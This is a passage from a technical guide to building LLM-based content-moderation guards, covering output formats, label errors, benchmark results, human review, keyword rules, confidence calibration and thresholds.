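The diagnoses are more relevant to guards than the accuracy figures are. Of the first 100 diagnoses, 96 gave the same error type, "formatting mismatch", and 58 questions then repeated that error on every attempt. A guard that put 96% of its flagged messages in the same category would always produce valid output, but its categories would be useless. The experiment didn't include a version that asked for the same five types without a mask, so it can't show that the mask caused the pattern. The evaluation also penalized small differences in wording, which could have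 made formatting look like the problem.

#### Matching the prompts

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues argue in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) that most of the apparent harm from masks comes from comparing outputs that had different prompts and formats. They tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters with and without a mask, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and the masked outputs matched or beat the unmasked ones in almost every case. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng and colleagues had also found that constrained decoding improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to about four points.

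Some of the gains come only from making the output parseable. On school maths problems with answers required in JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. Only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed as the required JSON, so nearly all of its answers counted as wrong even if the number was right. A program that removed code fences might have recovered many of these answers.

For some small models, the position of the reasoning mattered more than the mask. On a task that required joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B got 9.8% right when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 65.2% when it reasoned in plain text before the JSON, with a mask on the JSON in both cases. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the reasoning inside the field (79.6% against 76.4%). A developer with a very small guard model should therefore try plain-text reasoning before the verdict,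 while a `reason` field may be enough for a larger one.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask can't make the correct answer less likely under certain conditions. Let $y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the share of the model's probability that the mask permits at step $t$ on the way to it. Renormalising divides by each $Z_t$ in turn, so

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(y^*)$$

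The inequality holds because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that any reasoning before the answer stays the same. A mask that also covers the `reason` field could change the reasoning, and the proof doesn't rule out harm in that case.

The proof also counts an unusable answer as wrong, so it doesn't distinguish a missing verdict from a false alarm. In the earlier example of a guard that splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", suppose the correct label is "safe". The mask leaves accuracy at 45%, consistent with the proof, but doubles the false alarms because every unusable answer becomes "unsafe". Without the mask, the program could have sent the unusable answers to a human reviewer. Ray's small models showed the same shift on a larger scale.

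### What carries over to guards

Most of these experiments used maths, logic or multi-step questions, while a guard often chooses between two or three labels for a short message. Nguyen and colleagues ran the closest test, on film reviews from IMDb. The prompt asked for exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative", with no reasoning.

| Model | Mask permits the two labels | Mask permits only synonyms | Points lost with synonyms |
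|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 76.0% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 83.4% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 80.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.8% | 85.8% | 9.0 |

A mask that limited the models to the two labels barely changed their scores. Without it, three models scored exactly the same and the fourth scored 0.2 points lower, probably because they already answered with one of the labels. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when the mask permitted only words such as "Good" and "Disappointing" while the prompt still asked for the original labels. A guard could have the same problem if its policy told the model to answer "allow" or "deny" but its schema accepted only "safe" or "block", so developers should use the same words in both.

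Judging a film review is easier than applying a long policy, and the format seems to matter more when the task is harder. On school maths problems, the four models Fan tested all scored between 87% and 97%, and no format made a statistically significant difference. Many messages on a platform, such as explicit threats and ordinary greetings, are at least this easy to judge. The format is more likely to matter for borderline posts, like the offer of leftover pills, where the model has to combine several facts.

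Law questions may resemble those posts more than maths does, because they involve applying rules to facts. On 100 law questions, the long JSON schema raised Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 15 points, but on physics questions it lowered accuracy by 13. Fan suggests that the schema helped by making the model examine each option in turn. A guard's schema could similarly require a short comment on each relevant rule before the label. But this was a single run, and GPT-4o-mini lost 19 points with JSON across law, physics and philosophy combined, so the benefit may depend on the model.

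GuardReasoner reasons before giving its label and SentGuard gives its label first. Both do well after special training, so they provide only indirect evidence about which order is better. For a prompted guard, reasoning first is a sensible starting point when 150 milliseconds of extra delay is acceptable, because the maths results show that answering at once can greatly reduce accuracy, and a one-sentence reason adds little delay. A guard that has to keep up with a streaming chatbot will usually need to give the label first.

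A developer can test whether the guard should write its reason or its label first by running both orders on the same labelled messages, with the model, policy and label names unchanged. Only the messages on which the two orders disagree show which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 500 harmful messages, and the reason-first version is right on 28 of these and the label-first version on 12. Recall is then 3.2 percentage points higher with the reason first. If the two orders were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The developer also needs to compare the orders on a separate set of permitted messages, because a guard that writes its reason first may also flag more harmless posts.

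## When the verdict is valid but the label is wrong

A verdict can pass validation with the wrong label because the validator checks it only against the schema, not against the message or the policy. The post offering sixty leftover pills breaks the platform's rule on selling prescription drugs, yet `{"label": "safe"}` passes validation just as `{"label": "block"}` does. A guard that answered "safe" every time would always pass. On the platform with 5,000 harmful messages in a million, it would also be right 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. To find wrong labels, a developer has to compare the guard's labels with those of people who read the same messages.

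### Kinds of label error

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | The offer of leftover pills gets "safe" | The post stays up |
| Harmless discussion of harm flagged | "What were the deadliest terrorist attacks in history?" gets "block" | The user can't ask an ordinary question |
| Right label, wrong category | A threat gets "block" under "spam" | The threat goes to the wrong review queue |
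| Misread clause | A complaint about drug prices gets "block", although the policy permits it | The policy's exception has no effect |
| Contradictory fields | "safe", with `violent_crimes` listed | The program acts on one field and ignores the other |

The question about terrorist attacks comes from a policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its benchmark, which lists it as safe.

A misread policy clause leads to a miss or a false alarm, but developers should record these errors separately because rewriting the clause can sometimes fix them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared how models read the social network Bluesky's policy. The study divided the policy into 177 rules and asked each model to cite the parts that supported its label. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition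 of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Each model cited about half of the rules.

Whether a category is wrong depends partly on how categories are defined. White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* matches its own category for violence to three of Llama Guard's codes and two of OpenAI's categories. Models can also disagree about categories within a single policy. One post in Majumdar and colleagues' study was a crude insult about Christ. Gemma labelled it as intolerance because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labelled it as rude because of its language. Either label marks the post as a violation, but a platform might send it to different reviewers depending on the label.

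### Checking the fields against each other

Contradictory fields are the only one of these errors that a program can detect from the verdict alone. The check takes a few lines:

```python
def contradiction(verdict):
    has_violation = bool(verdict["categories"])
    if verdict["label"] == "safe" and has_violation:
        return "safe, but lists a violation"
    if verdict["label"] == "block" and not has_violation:
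        return "block, but lists no violation"
    return None
```

The function returns the first message when the verdict is "safe" but its list contains `violent_crimes`. It accepts "review" with or without a category, since the guard may be unsure whether any rule applies. The output format in OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard also matches the category to the verdict, with a rule's number for violating content and an empty category for permitted content.

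When the label and the categories contradict each other, the program can't determine which is wrong, so it should send the message to a reviewer or treat the verdict as missing. A developer can also rule out contradictions by having the guard return only categories and computing the label from them. The schema then needs a category such as "unsure" to replace the "review" label.

The check misses every wrong verdict whose fields agree. A guard that fails to detect the offer of pills will usually return "safe" with an empty list, and those two fields match. A wrong verdict with matching fields is especially likely when the guard writes its label first.

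### Benchmarks of guard models

Artificial Analysis's 2026 benchmark gave each guard the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written requests) and 450 from XSTest. The main score is the average of the F1 scores on the three sets, so each XSTest prompt has about eleven times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt. Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of safe content allowed, which is more useful to a developer who knows which kind of error is worse. The benchmark tested only users' prompts, so the scores don't measure how well the guards judge a chatbot's answers.

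NVIDIA was a partner in the benchmark and made several of the guards tested. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it published its prompts, so others can repeat the test.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI trained from its open gpt-oss models. In the hardest test, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as right only if the model labelled the text correctly under all of them. The other two tests used ToxicChat and a set of moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022.

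| Model | Right on all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are lower than the guard's accuracy on each policy, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If the prompt contained ten policies and the errors were independent, a guard that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3%. The column does show that a guard's full set of verdicts becomes less reliable when it has to apply many policies at once. OpenAI's guide also reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy from each added policy.

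Guard training raised the gpt-oss models' scores 11 to 14 points on the multi-policy test, but only 3 to 4 points on the two simpler sets. GPT-5, a general model, beat both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, mostly under its own policies. For comparison, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *nemotron content safety* reports an F1 of 82.4 for one of NVIDIA's guards on OpenAI's moderation set, though with different test software.

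OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't match the policy in the prompt. It chose not to train the reasoning directly so that developers can study how the model reaches its labels. A reviewer should therefore compare even a persuasive reason with the policy. A program can check whether a cited rule exists, but not whether it applies to the message.

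### News comments

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested general models on 1,251,487 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments on news sites. This is far more content than these benchmarks contain. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters, usually four, called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met this threshold. The models answered the same question as the raters, choosing among "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic".

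| Labeller | Share flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 0.10 |
| Detoxify, a small trained classifier | 3.8% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

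$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Haiku agreed with the raters' majority on 80% of comments. Both label most comments harmless, so they would agree on about 73.5% by chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is $(0.80 - 0.735)/(1 - 0.735)$, or about 0.25.

Haiku found more of the toxic comments than a single human rater, but its false-positive rate was almost three times as high. About 217,000 of its flags, or 78%, were on comments that most raters didn't call toxic. Each answer was a single letter, with thinking switched off and no tool call, so neither broken JSON nor a forced call caused the errors. A guard that gives a reason before its label might do better.

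Second-person words such as "you" and "your" cause many of the false alarms. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. For a single rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" throughout a sample, the share of harmless comments that Haiku flagged fell from 18.8% to 15.8%, but its recall also fell, from 65.0% to 60.7%.

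A forum where people mostly reply to one another would therefore get more false positives than a site where they mostly comment on the article. An average false-positive rate doesn't show this difference, so developers should also calculate the rate separately for each kind of message, such as replies and first posts.

### Posts from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues used 4,000 Bluesky posts, some with images. They took 1,000 at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had already moderated, 1,000 that resembled the moderated ones and 1,000 from verified organisations. The table shows results on the first two groups. The models had the full Bluesky policy in the prompt except where marked in the table.

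| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 60 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 52 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 44% | 62% | 52 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30% | 83% | 44 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 41 | 92 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16% | 50% | 24 | 73 |
| Llama Guard 4 with its own list of hazards | 9% | 42% | 14 | 67 |
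| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% | 22 | 91 |

All five general models score 92 on the moderated posts, where 84% are harmful, and much lower on the random posts, where only 2.7%, or about 27 posts, are harmful. The random posts are the better guide to live traffic, but they include too few harmful posts to rank the models with certainty. Gemini's true recall, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 82%. The gap between the general models and Llama Guard is more reliable because it also appears on the moderated posts.

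Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout, so the comparison suggests that guard training made the model worse at this task. OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, probably because OpenAI trained its guard to follow the policy in the prompt. Llama Guard learned a fixed list of hazards from conversations with AI systems, and replacing that list with Bluesky's policy only partly closed the gap. Shieldstral, a newer guard trained to follow supplied policies, found 96% of the harmful random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts, compared with 10% for the Mistral model it is based on.

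### Reclaimed slurs

Some messages make friendly use of words that a guard has learned to associate with harm. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested 300 posts that each contain one of three slurs. For each post, at least five people from the targeted community judged whether the slur was derogatory or reclaimed (used within the community with pride or affection).

Every system agreed poorly with the annotators' majority, with kappa between -0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that rate, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. All the systems did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

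Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the community, which a guard often can't tell from the post. WildGuard was also designed for requests to chatbots, not social posts, and the general models in the test are fairly old. But a platform that used these guards on its users' posts would still block the people its hate-speech rule is meant to protect.

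### Why people dispute the right label

These studies count a guard as wrong when it disagrees with people, but people also disagree with one another. In Yue and Vance's data, a single rater's kappa with the majority of the other raters was 0.43, so a guard is unlikely to reach a kappa of 1 on such labels.

Labels also depend on how much context the raters see. The original Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone and called 7.2% of one set of replies toxic. Other raters, who also saw the comment that each reply answered, called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Part of the difference may come from the change of raters.

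In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labelled every post and agreed well overall (kappa 0.81). But on posts where Gemma and Qwen had disagreed, two of the researchers agreed much less about which model had made the better decision (kappa 0.27). These are the posts a platform most needs people to settle.

A written policy resolves some of these disputes by moving the boundary between safe and unsafe content. When the models were given only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged. These rules came from Hive, the company whose classifier Bluesky uses, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow.

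Different policies can also make opposite labels correct. Artificial Analysis's policy lists a request for a steamy romance scene between consenting adults as safe, while one of the NVIDIA guards in the same benchmark has "Sexual" among its hazards. If the two guards disagree on such a request, one will be marked wrong against the dataset's label even though each followed its own policy. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticises many existing benchmarks for using improvised lists of risks and overlooking that the same category can mean different things in different fields. A developer should therefore have several people label a sample of the platform's own messages under its own policy.

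### Clearer policies and examples

OpenAI's guide recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they leave the model to decide when a rule applies. The policy should also specify which rule applies when two conflict and which cases go to a person.

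Detailed policies improved F1 on random posts by up to 25% in the Bluesky results, but other attempts to correct models through the prompt did less well. Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone directly isn't toxic in itself. This made the problem slightly worse, judging by how steeply the share of flagged comments rose from one level of replies to the next, compared with the raters' labels. Letting the model think before it answered made the problem much worse.

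When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The definitions lowered ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation for both reclaimed and derogatory posts. Its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest apparent gain, but it was no better at telling the two uses apart and was more likely to miss real abuse.

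Bluesky's rules gave the models information they couldn't otherwise have had about which content the platform permits. The correction for "you" was meant to make Haiku ignore a cue it had presumably learned in training, which may be harder to do through a prompt than supplying missing information. In either case, a developer should test a new prompt sentence on both harmful and permitted messages before deploying it, since a drop in false alarms can come with an equal drop in recall.

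Examples bring smaller and less predictable gains. Eight labelled comments in the prompt raised Haiku's kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but strengthened its bias against "you". On Bluesky's random posts, replacing the policy details with typical moderated posts left Gemini's F1 almost unchanged, at 59. Gemma's recall of harmful posts rose from 67% to 92%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. Using the past posts most similar to the one under review as examples led the models to flag too many posts, especially as rude. Examples also made labelling roughly three times as expensive with Gemini and GPT-5.6. Much of that cost came from images, so a text-only guard would cost less.

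### Human review of a middle label

A "review" label lets the guard pass uncertain messages to a person. How much this helps depends on how many of the guard's errors get that label. The guard in the million-message example misses 500 harmful messages and flags 19,900 permitted ones. Suppose it can now use a "review" label, and it sends 200 of those misses and 11,800 of those false alarms to a reviewer and blocks the other messages it flagged. Reviewing the 12,000 messages at one minute each would take 200 hours.

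| | Harmful messages that pass | Permitted messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No "review" label | 500 | 19,900 |
| Reviewer who makes no mistakes | 300 | 8,100 |
| Reviewer with the error rates of Yue and Vance's single rater | 381 | 8,867 |

Even an imperfect reviewer removes more than half of the wrongful blocks in this example. But the last row is probably optimistic, because the messages sent to review are the difficult ones that people disagree about most. For messages with serious consequences, a platform could ask two reviewers and bring in a third when they differ.

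Reviewers never see the harmful messages that the guard confidently labels "safe". A platform can look for these in a random sample of the messages it let through, but they are rare. In the original example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about five. Finding them through user reports probably takes less work. The guard could also return a confidence score, and the program could send messages with low scores to review, but this only works if scores tend to be lower when the label is wrong.

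### Hard rules that can only escalate

Temporal's recipe adds fixed rules after the model's verdict, which search the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned keywords. People sometimes write content to influence the guard, and Temporal gives this as one reason not to rely on a model alone. A simplified version of its code looks like this:

```python
def apply_hard_rules(text, verdict):
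    if verdict["label"] == "block":
        return verdict
    rule = first_matching_rule(text)
    if rule is None:
        return verdict
    return {"label": "block",
            "rule": rule,
            "model_verdict": verdict}
```

In Temporal's example, a user praises a product and then gives an email address for "a special deal". Claude labels the comment "safe" because it seems promotional but harmless. The platform's privacy rule forbids email addresses, so the program changes the label to "block". The program keeps Claude's original label and reasoning with the new label, so an auditor can see why the two differ.

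If $G$ is the set of messages that the guard blocks and $R$ is the set that match a rule, the program blocks $G \cup R$. This set contains all of $G$, so adding rules can't lower the program's recall, but it can't lower the false-positive rate either. If the guard wrongly blocks a question about terrorist attacks, no rule of this kind can unblock it.

The rules can also add false alarms. Suppose a list of banned keywords matches 1,000 messages that the guard in the original example allowed, and 100 of them are harmful. Misses fall from 500 to 400, which raises recall from 90% to 92%. But the program blocks another 900 permitted messages, so nine out of ten new blocks are wrong. For instance, a ban on the word "killed" would block the harmless remark that an actor "killed it".

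Hard rules therefore work best when a match is itself the violation, as with email addresses on a platform that forbids them all. For keywords whose meaning depends on context, a developer could have the code escalate "safe" to "review" instead of "block". Temporal suggests logging every override. If people label a sample of the logged messages, the developer can see which rules are mostly wrong and remove them.

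Temporal's program applies the rules only after Claude has answered, so they don't run if the request fails. A developer can run them first, which also saves the cost of a model call whenever a rule matches. But the log then has no model verdict to compare with the rule in those cases.

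## Where confidence scores come from and how far to trust them

A guard can pass messages with doubtful verdicts to a reviewer only if the program can identify those verdicts. Developers usually rely on a confidence score for this, but the term can refer to three different numbers.

| Score | How the guard produces it | Where the program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | The model generates digits, such as `0.9`, in a field of the verdict | In the tool call's arguments |
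| Label-token probability | The model computes it at the moment it picks the label | Outside the arguments, if the server reports it |
| Classifier-head output | A small trained component computes it from the model's internal representation of the message | In the guard's own output, with no tool call |

The model writes a confidence score the same way it writes the rest of the verdict, by generating text that is likely to follow what came before. The score need not match the probability the model gave the label. In Temporal's schema, `confidence` comes right after the classification, so the model rates a label it has already chosen. Most vendors don't enforce a range for the number.

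A tool call's arguments contain the label and any confidence score the model wrote, but not the probability the model assigned to the label when generating it. Anyone who serves an open model can usually have the server return token probabilities. Customers of a hosted model depend on the vendor, which may return them only for some models or only for ordinary replies. A developer can check by requesting probabilities with a forced tool call and seeing whether the response includes them for the tokens in the arguments.

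Software on top of the model can also discard the probabilities. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard* pages both list the score as empty. The *gpt-oss-safeguard* page attributes this to the model giving a discrete verdict rather than a calibrated probability. Both guards have open weights, so a developer can bypass Mozilla.ai's library and read the label's probability directly.

### The two-label score

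The usual way to turn token probabilities into a score is to compare the two labels and ignore every other token:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{unsafe}) + p(\text{safe})}$$

ShieldGemma's prompt asks whether the text violates a policy, and its labels are "Yes" and "No". According to *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), ShieldGemma generates a single token, so one pass through the model is enough. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.27 and "No" 0.63, the score is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. The model would write "No", but a cautious platform could still block every message that scores above 0.25.

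The formula also returns a score when the model was unlikely to write either label. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.003 and "safe" 0.001. The score is 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident "unsafe", but 99.6% of the probability is on other tokens, such as a line break or the first word of a refusal. The program should check the sum of the two probabilities, here 0.004, before it uses the score.

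Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Unread or Unenforced?* that they read one guard's label probabilities at the wrong position. The guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, so the labels had almost no probability at the first position, and its measured block rate was zero even though it blocks almost everything. They now report the average sum of the two label probabilities for every run and treat a value far from 1 as a formatting failure. A leading space can cause the same error, because " unsafe" and "unsafe" may be different tokens.

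The sum of the label probabilities is informative only if the server reports their values from before any masking. If a mask permits only two single-token labels, their probabilities after masking always add up to 1.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show how to get the label probabilities for a JSON verdict from an open model without generating the object. They append the partial text `{"classification": "` to the prompt and read the probabilities of the next token, which is then nearly always one of the labels. If a label takes several tokens, the developer has to multiply the probabilities of those tokens.

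### Calibration

A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

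Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ the total. A constructed example with 1,000 verdicts shows the calculation.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 87% | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to 0.095, so the ECE is 9.5%. This guard is overconfident in every bin. Of the 700 verdicts with confidence near 1, 91 are wrong.

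Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found the same pattern in real guards. They tested nine guards on 12 sets of prompts and responses, using the two-label score. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most of the confidences they plotted were above 90%. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 34.9%, so a guard can label well and still give misleading scores.

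Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, repeated the comparison with newer guards on seven test sets.

| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on a single set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 2% and 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 2% and 27% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 2% and 24% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 3% and 21% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 3% and 27% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3% and 27% |

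LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' model, compares how well the whole text fits each label instead of predicting a label token. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 is small compared with the differences between test sets. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 7.7% for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, but Liu and colleagues report 14.5%, so comparisons are only fair within one study.

#### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training. It divides the log-odds of the score by a constant $T$ that the developer fits on labelled messages. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.85, while 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no label changes. Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered Llama Guard's average ECE for prompt classification from 28.5% to 26.3% but left Llama Guard 3's at 16.1%. A constant fitted on the platform's own messages would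 probably do better.

Another method, which needs no labelled messages, measures how the guard scores a blank message and corrects its other scores for the bias this reveals. It lowered Llama Guard's ECE on prompts to 25.8% but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

#### What calibration leaves out

A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. On the platform where 0.5% of messages are harmful, a guard that labels every message "safe" with a confidence of 0.995 has an ECE of zero but catches none of the harmful messages.

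Scores calibrated on a benchmark also can't be read as probabilities on live traffic if harmful messages are much rarer there. Suppose half of the benchmark's messages are harmful, and a message with an unsafe score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being harmful. That score is then four times as common among harmful messages as among permitted ones. The platform has 199 permitted messages for every harmful one, so the odds that a message with the same score is harmful are 4 to 199, or about a 2% chance. Even a score of 0.99 would mean a chance of only about 33%. This calculation assumes that harmful and permitted messages on the platform resemble those in the benchmark.

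### Choosing a threshold

A program turns a score into an action by comparing it with a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. Chegini and colleagues measured this for a version of Llama 3 8B trained as a guard that reasons before giving its label. The table applies that model's rates on ToxicChat to the platform with 5,000 harmful messages in a million.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmful messages caught | Permitted messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
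|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5), 6.7% false positives | 88.4% | 4,420 | 66,665 | 6% |
| Raised to allow 5% | 74.3% | 3,715 | 49,750 | 7% |
| Raised to allow 3% | 58.0% | 2,900 | 29,850 | 9% |
| Raised to allow 1% | 27.3% | 1,365 | 9,950 | 12% |

Going from 3% to 1% avoids flagging 19,900 permitted messages but misses another 1,535 harmful ones. The better choice depends on what happens to a flagged message. A platform that blocks flagged messages automatically may prefer 1%, while one that only sends them for review can accept more false alarms if it has enough reviewers.

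There is no special reason to use the default threshold of 0.5. In Lek and colleagues' tests on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of only 25 out of 100 at that threshold. Yet its scores ranked harmful responses above harmless ones fairly well, with 87 out of 100 on a measure that covers all thresholds. Many harmful responses scored below 0.5, so a lower threshold would probably have caught far more of them.

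To set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, a developer can score a sample of permitted messages and find the value that 1% of them exceed. In a sample of 10,000, 100 messages lie above the threshold, which is enough for a reasonable estimate, but in a sample of 200 only two do, so one unusual message would move the threshold. Temperature scaling doesn't improve the trade-off between false positives and missed violations, because it keeps the messages in the same order by score.

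### Why written confidence and reasoning make poor scores

A threshold only works if the scores vary enough. Suppose a guard writes a risk of 0.95 for 70% of harmful messages and 3% of permitted ones, and never writes anything higher. A threshold of 0.95 gives a false-positive rate of 3%. Any higher threshold flags nothing, so recall at a 1% false-positive limit is zero.

Chegini and colleagues found this in practice when they tested models on safety classification and on detecting answers that their source documents don't support. Token probabilities did much better than written confidence at low false-positive rates, and on several datasets the written scores had zero recall at a 1% false-positive rate. They don't attribute this to models' preference for round numbers, but a preference for a few values would produce it. A schema that lists five permitted values for `confidence` gives the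 developer at most five useful thresholds.

The models studied date from 2024 and 2025, so a current general model may give more useful confidence scores. A developer can check by grouping labelled messages by the confidence score the model wrote and comparing the error rates. If verdicts at 0.7 are wrong no more often than verdicts at 0.95, the confidence field is not worth using.

Token probabilities are less useful as confidence scores when the model reasons first. By the time it reaches the label, it has usually argued for one answer, so that answer is almost certain to follow whether or not it is correct. In one example, a harmless ToxicChat message had a 9% probability of "unsafe" before the reasoning and 99% after it. Averaged over nine safety tests, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved overall accuracy.

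A guard that writes its reason before its label may therefore choose better labels but give worse scores. A developer who needs both can also read the label probabilities before any reasoning. Chegini and colleagues combined the scores from the two modes and recovered most of the benefits of each, but this required a second pass. Written confidence, by contrast, improved modestly with reasoning. If a hosted model offers only written confidence, the schema should probably put the reason before it.

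### Classifier heads and deferral

A classifier head produces a score without generating text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes one built for ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that reads text and images. The model converts the request and response into a list of numbers. The head compares this list with two learned reference points for safe content and four for harmful content, and the score depends on which group is closer.

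ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after temperature scaling. GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that reasons before giving its label, gave 99.8% of messages a label-token score of almost exactly 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL. It was slightly more accurate on responses but less accurate on prompts, mostly those that consist of an image. The two guards have different base models, so ResponseGuard's head alone may not explain these results.

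Na then let ResponseGuard defer the half of its cases with the lowest confidence. The error rate was 17.2% overall and 5.5% on the remaining half. The deferred half must have had an error rate of about 29%, so the scores did identify the difficult cases. Half of a million messages would be more than any team of reviewers could handle, but the program could send most of the deferred messages to a larger model.

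A deferral threshold may stop working when the developer changes how the guard receives its content. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned thresholds on development data and then tested them on unfamiliar formats, such as agents' actions and prompts that contain a policy. Without calibration training, the confidence scores were not stable across formats. The paper also warns against judging a guard only by the cases it doesn't defer, since a guard can score well by deferring all but the easy ones. Developers should report the share of messages deferred along with the accuracy on the rest.

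### GLiGuard

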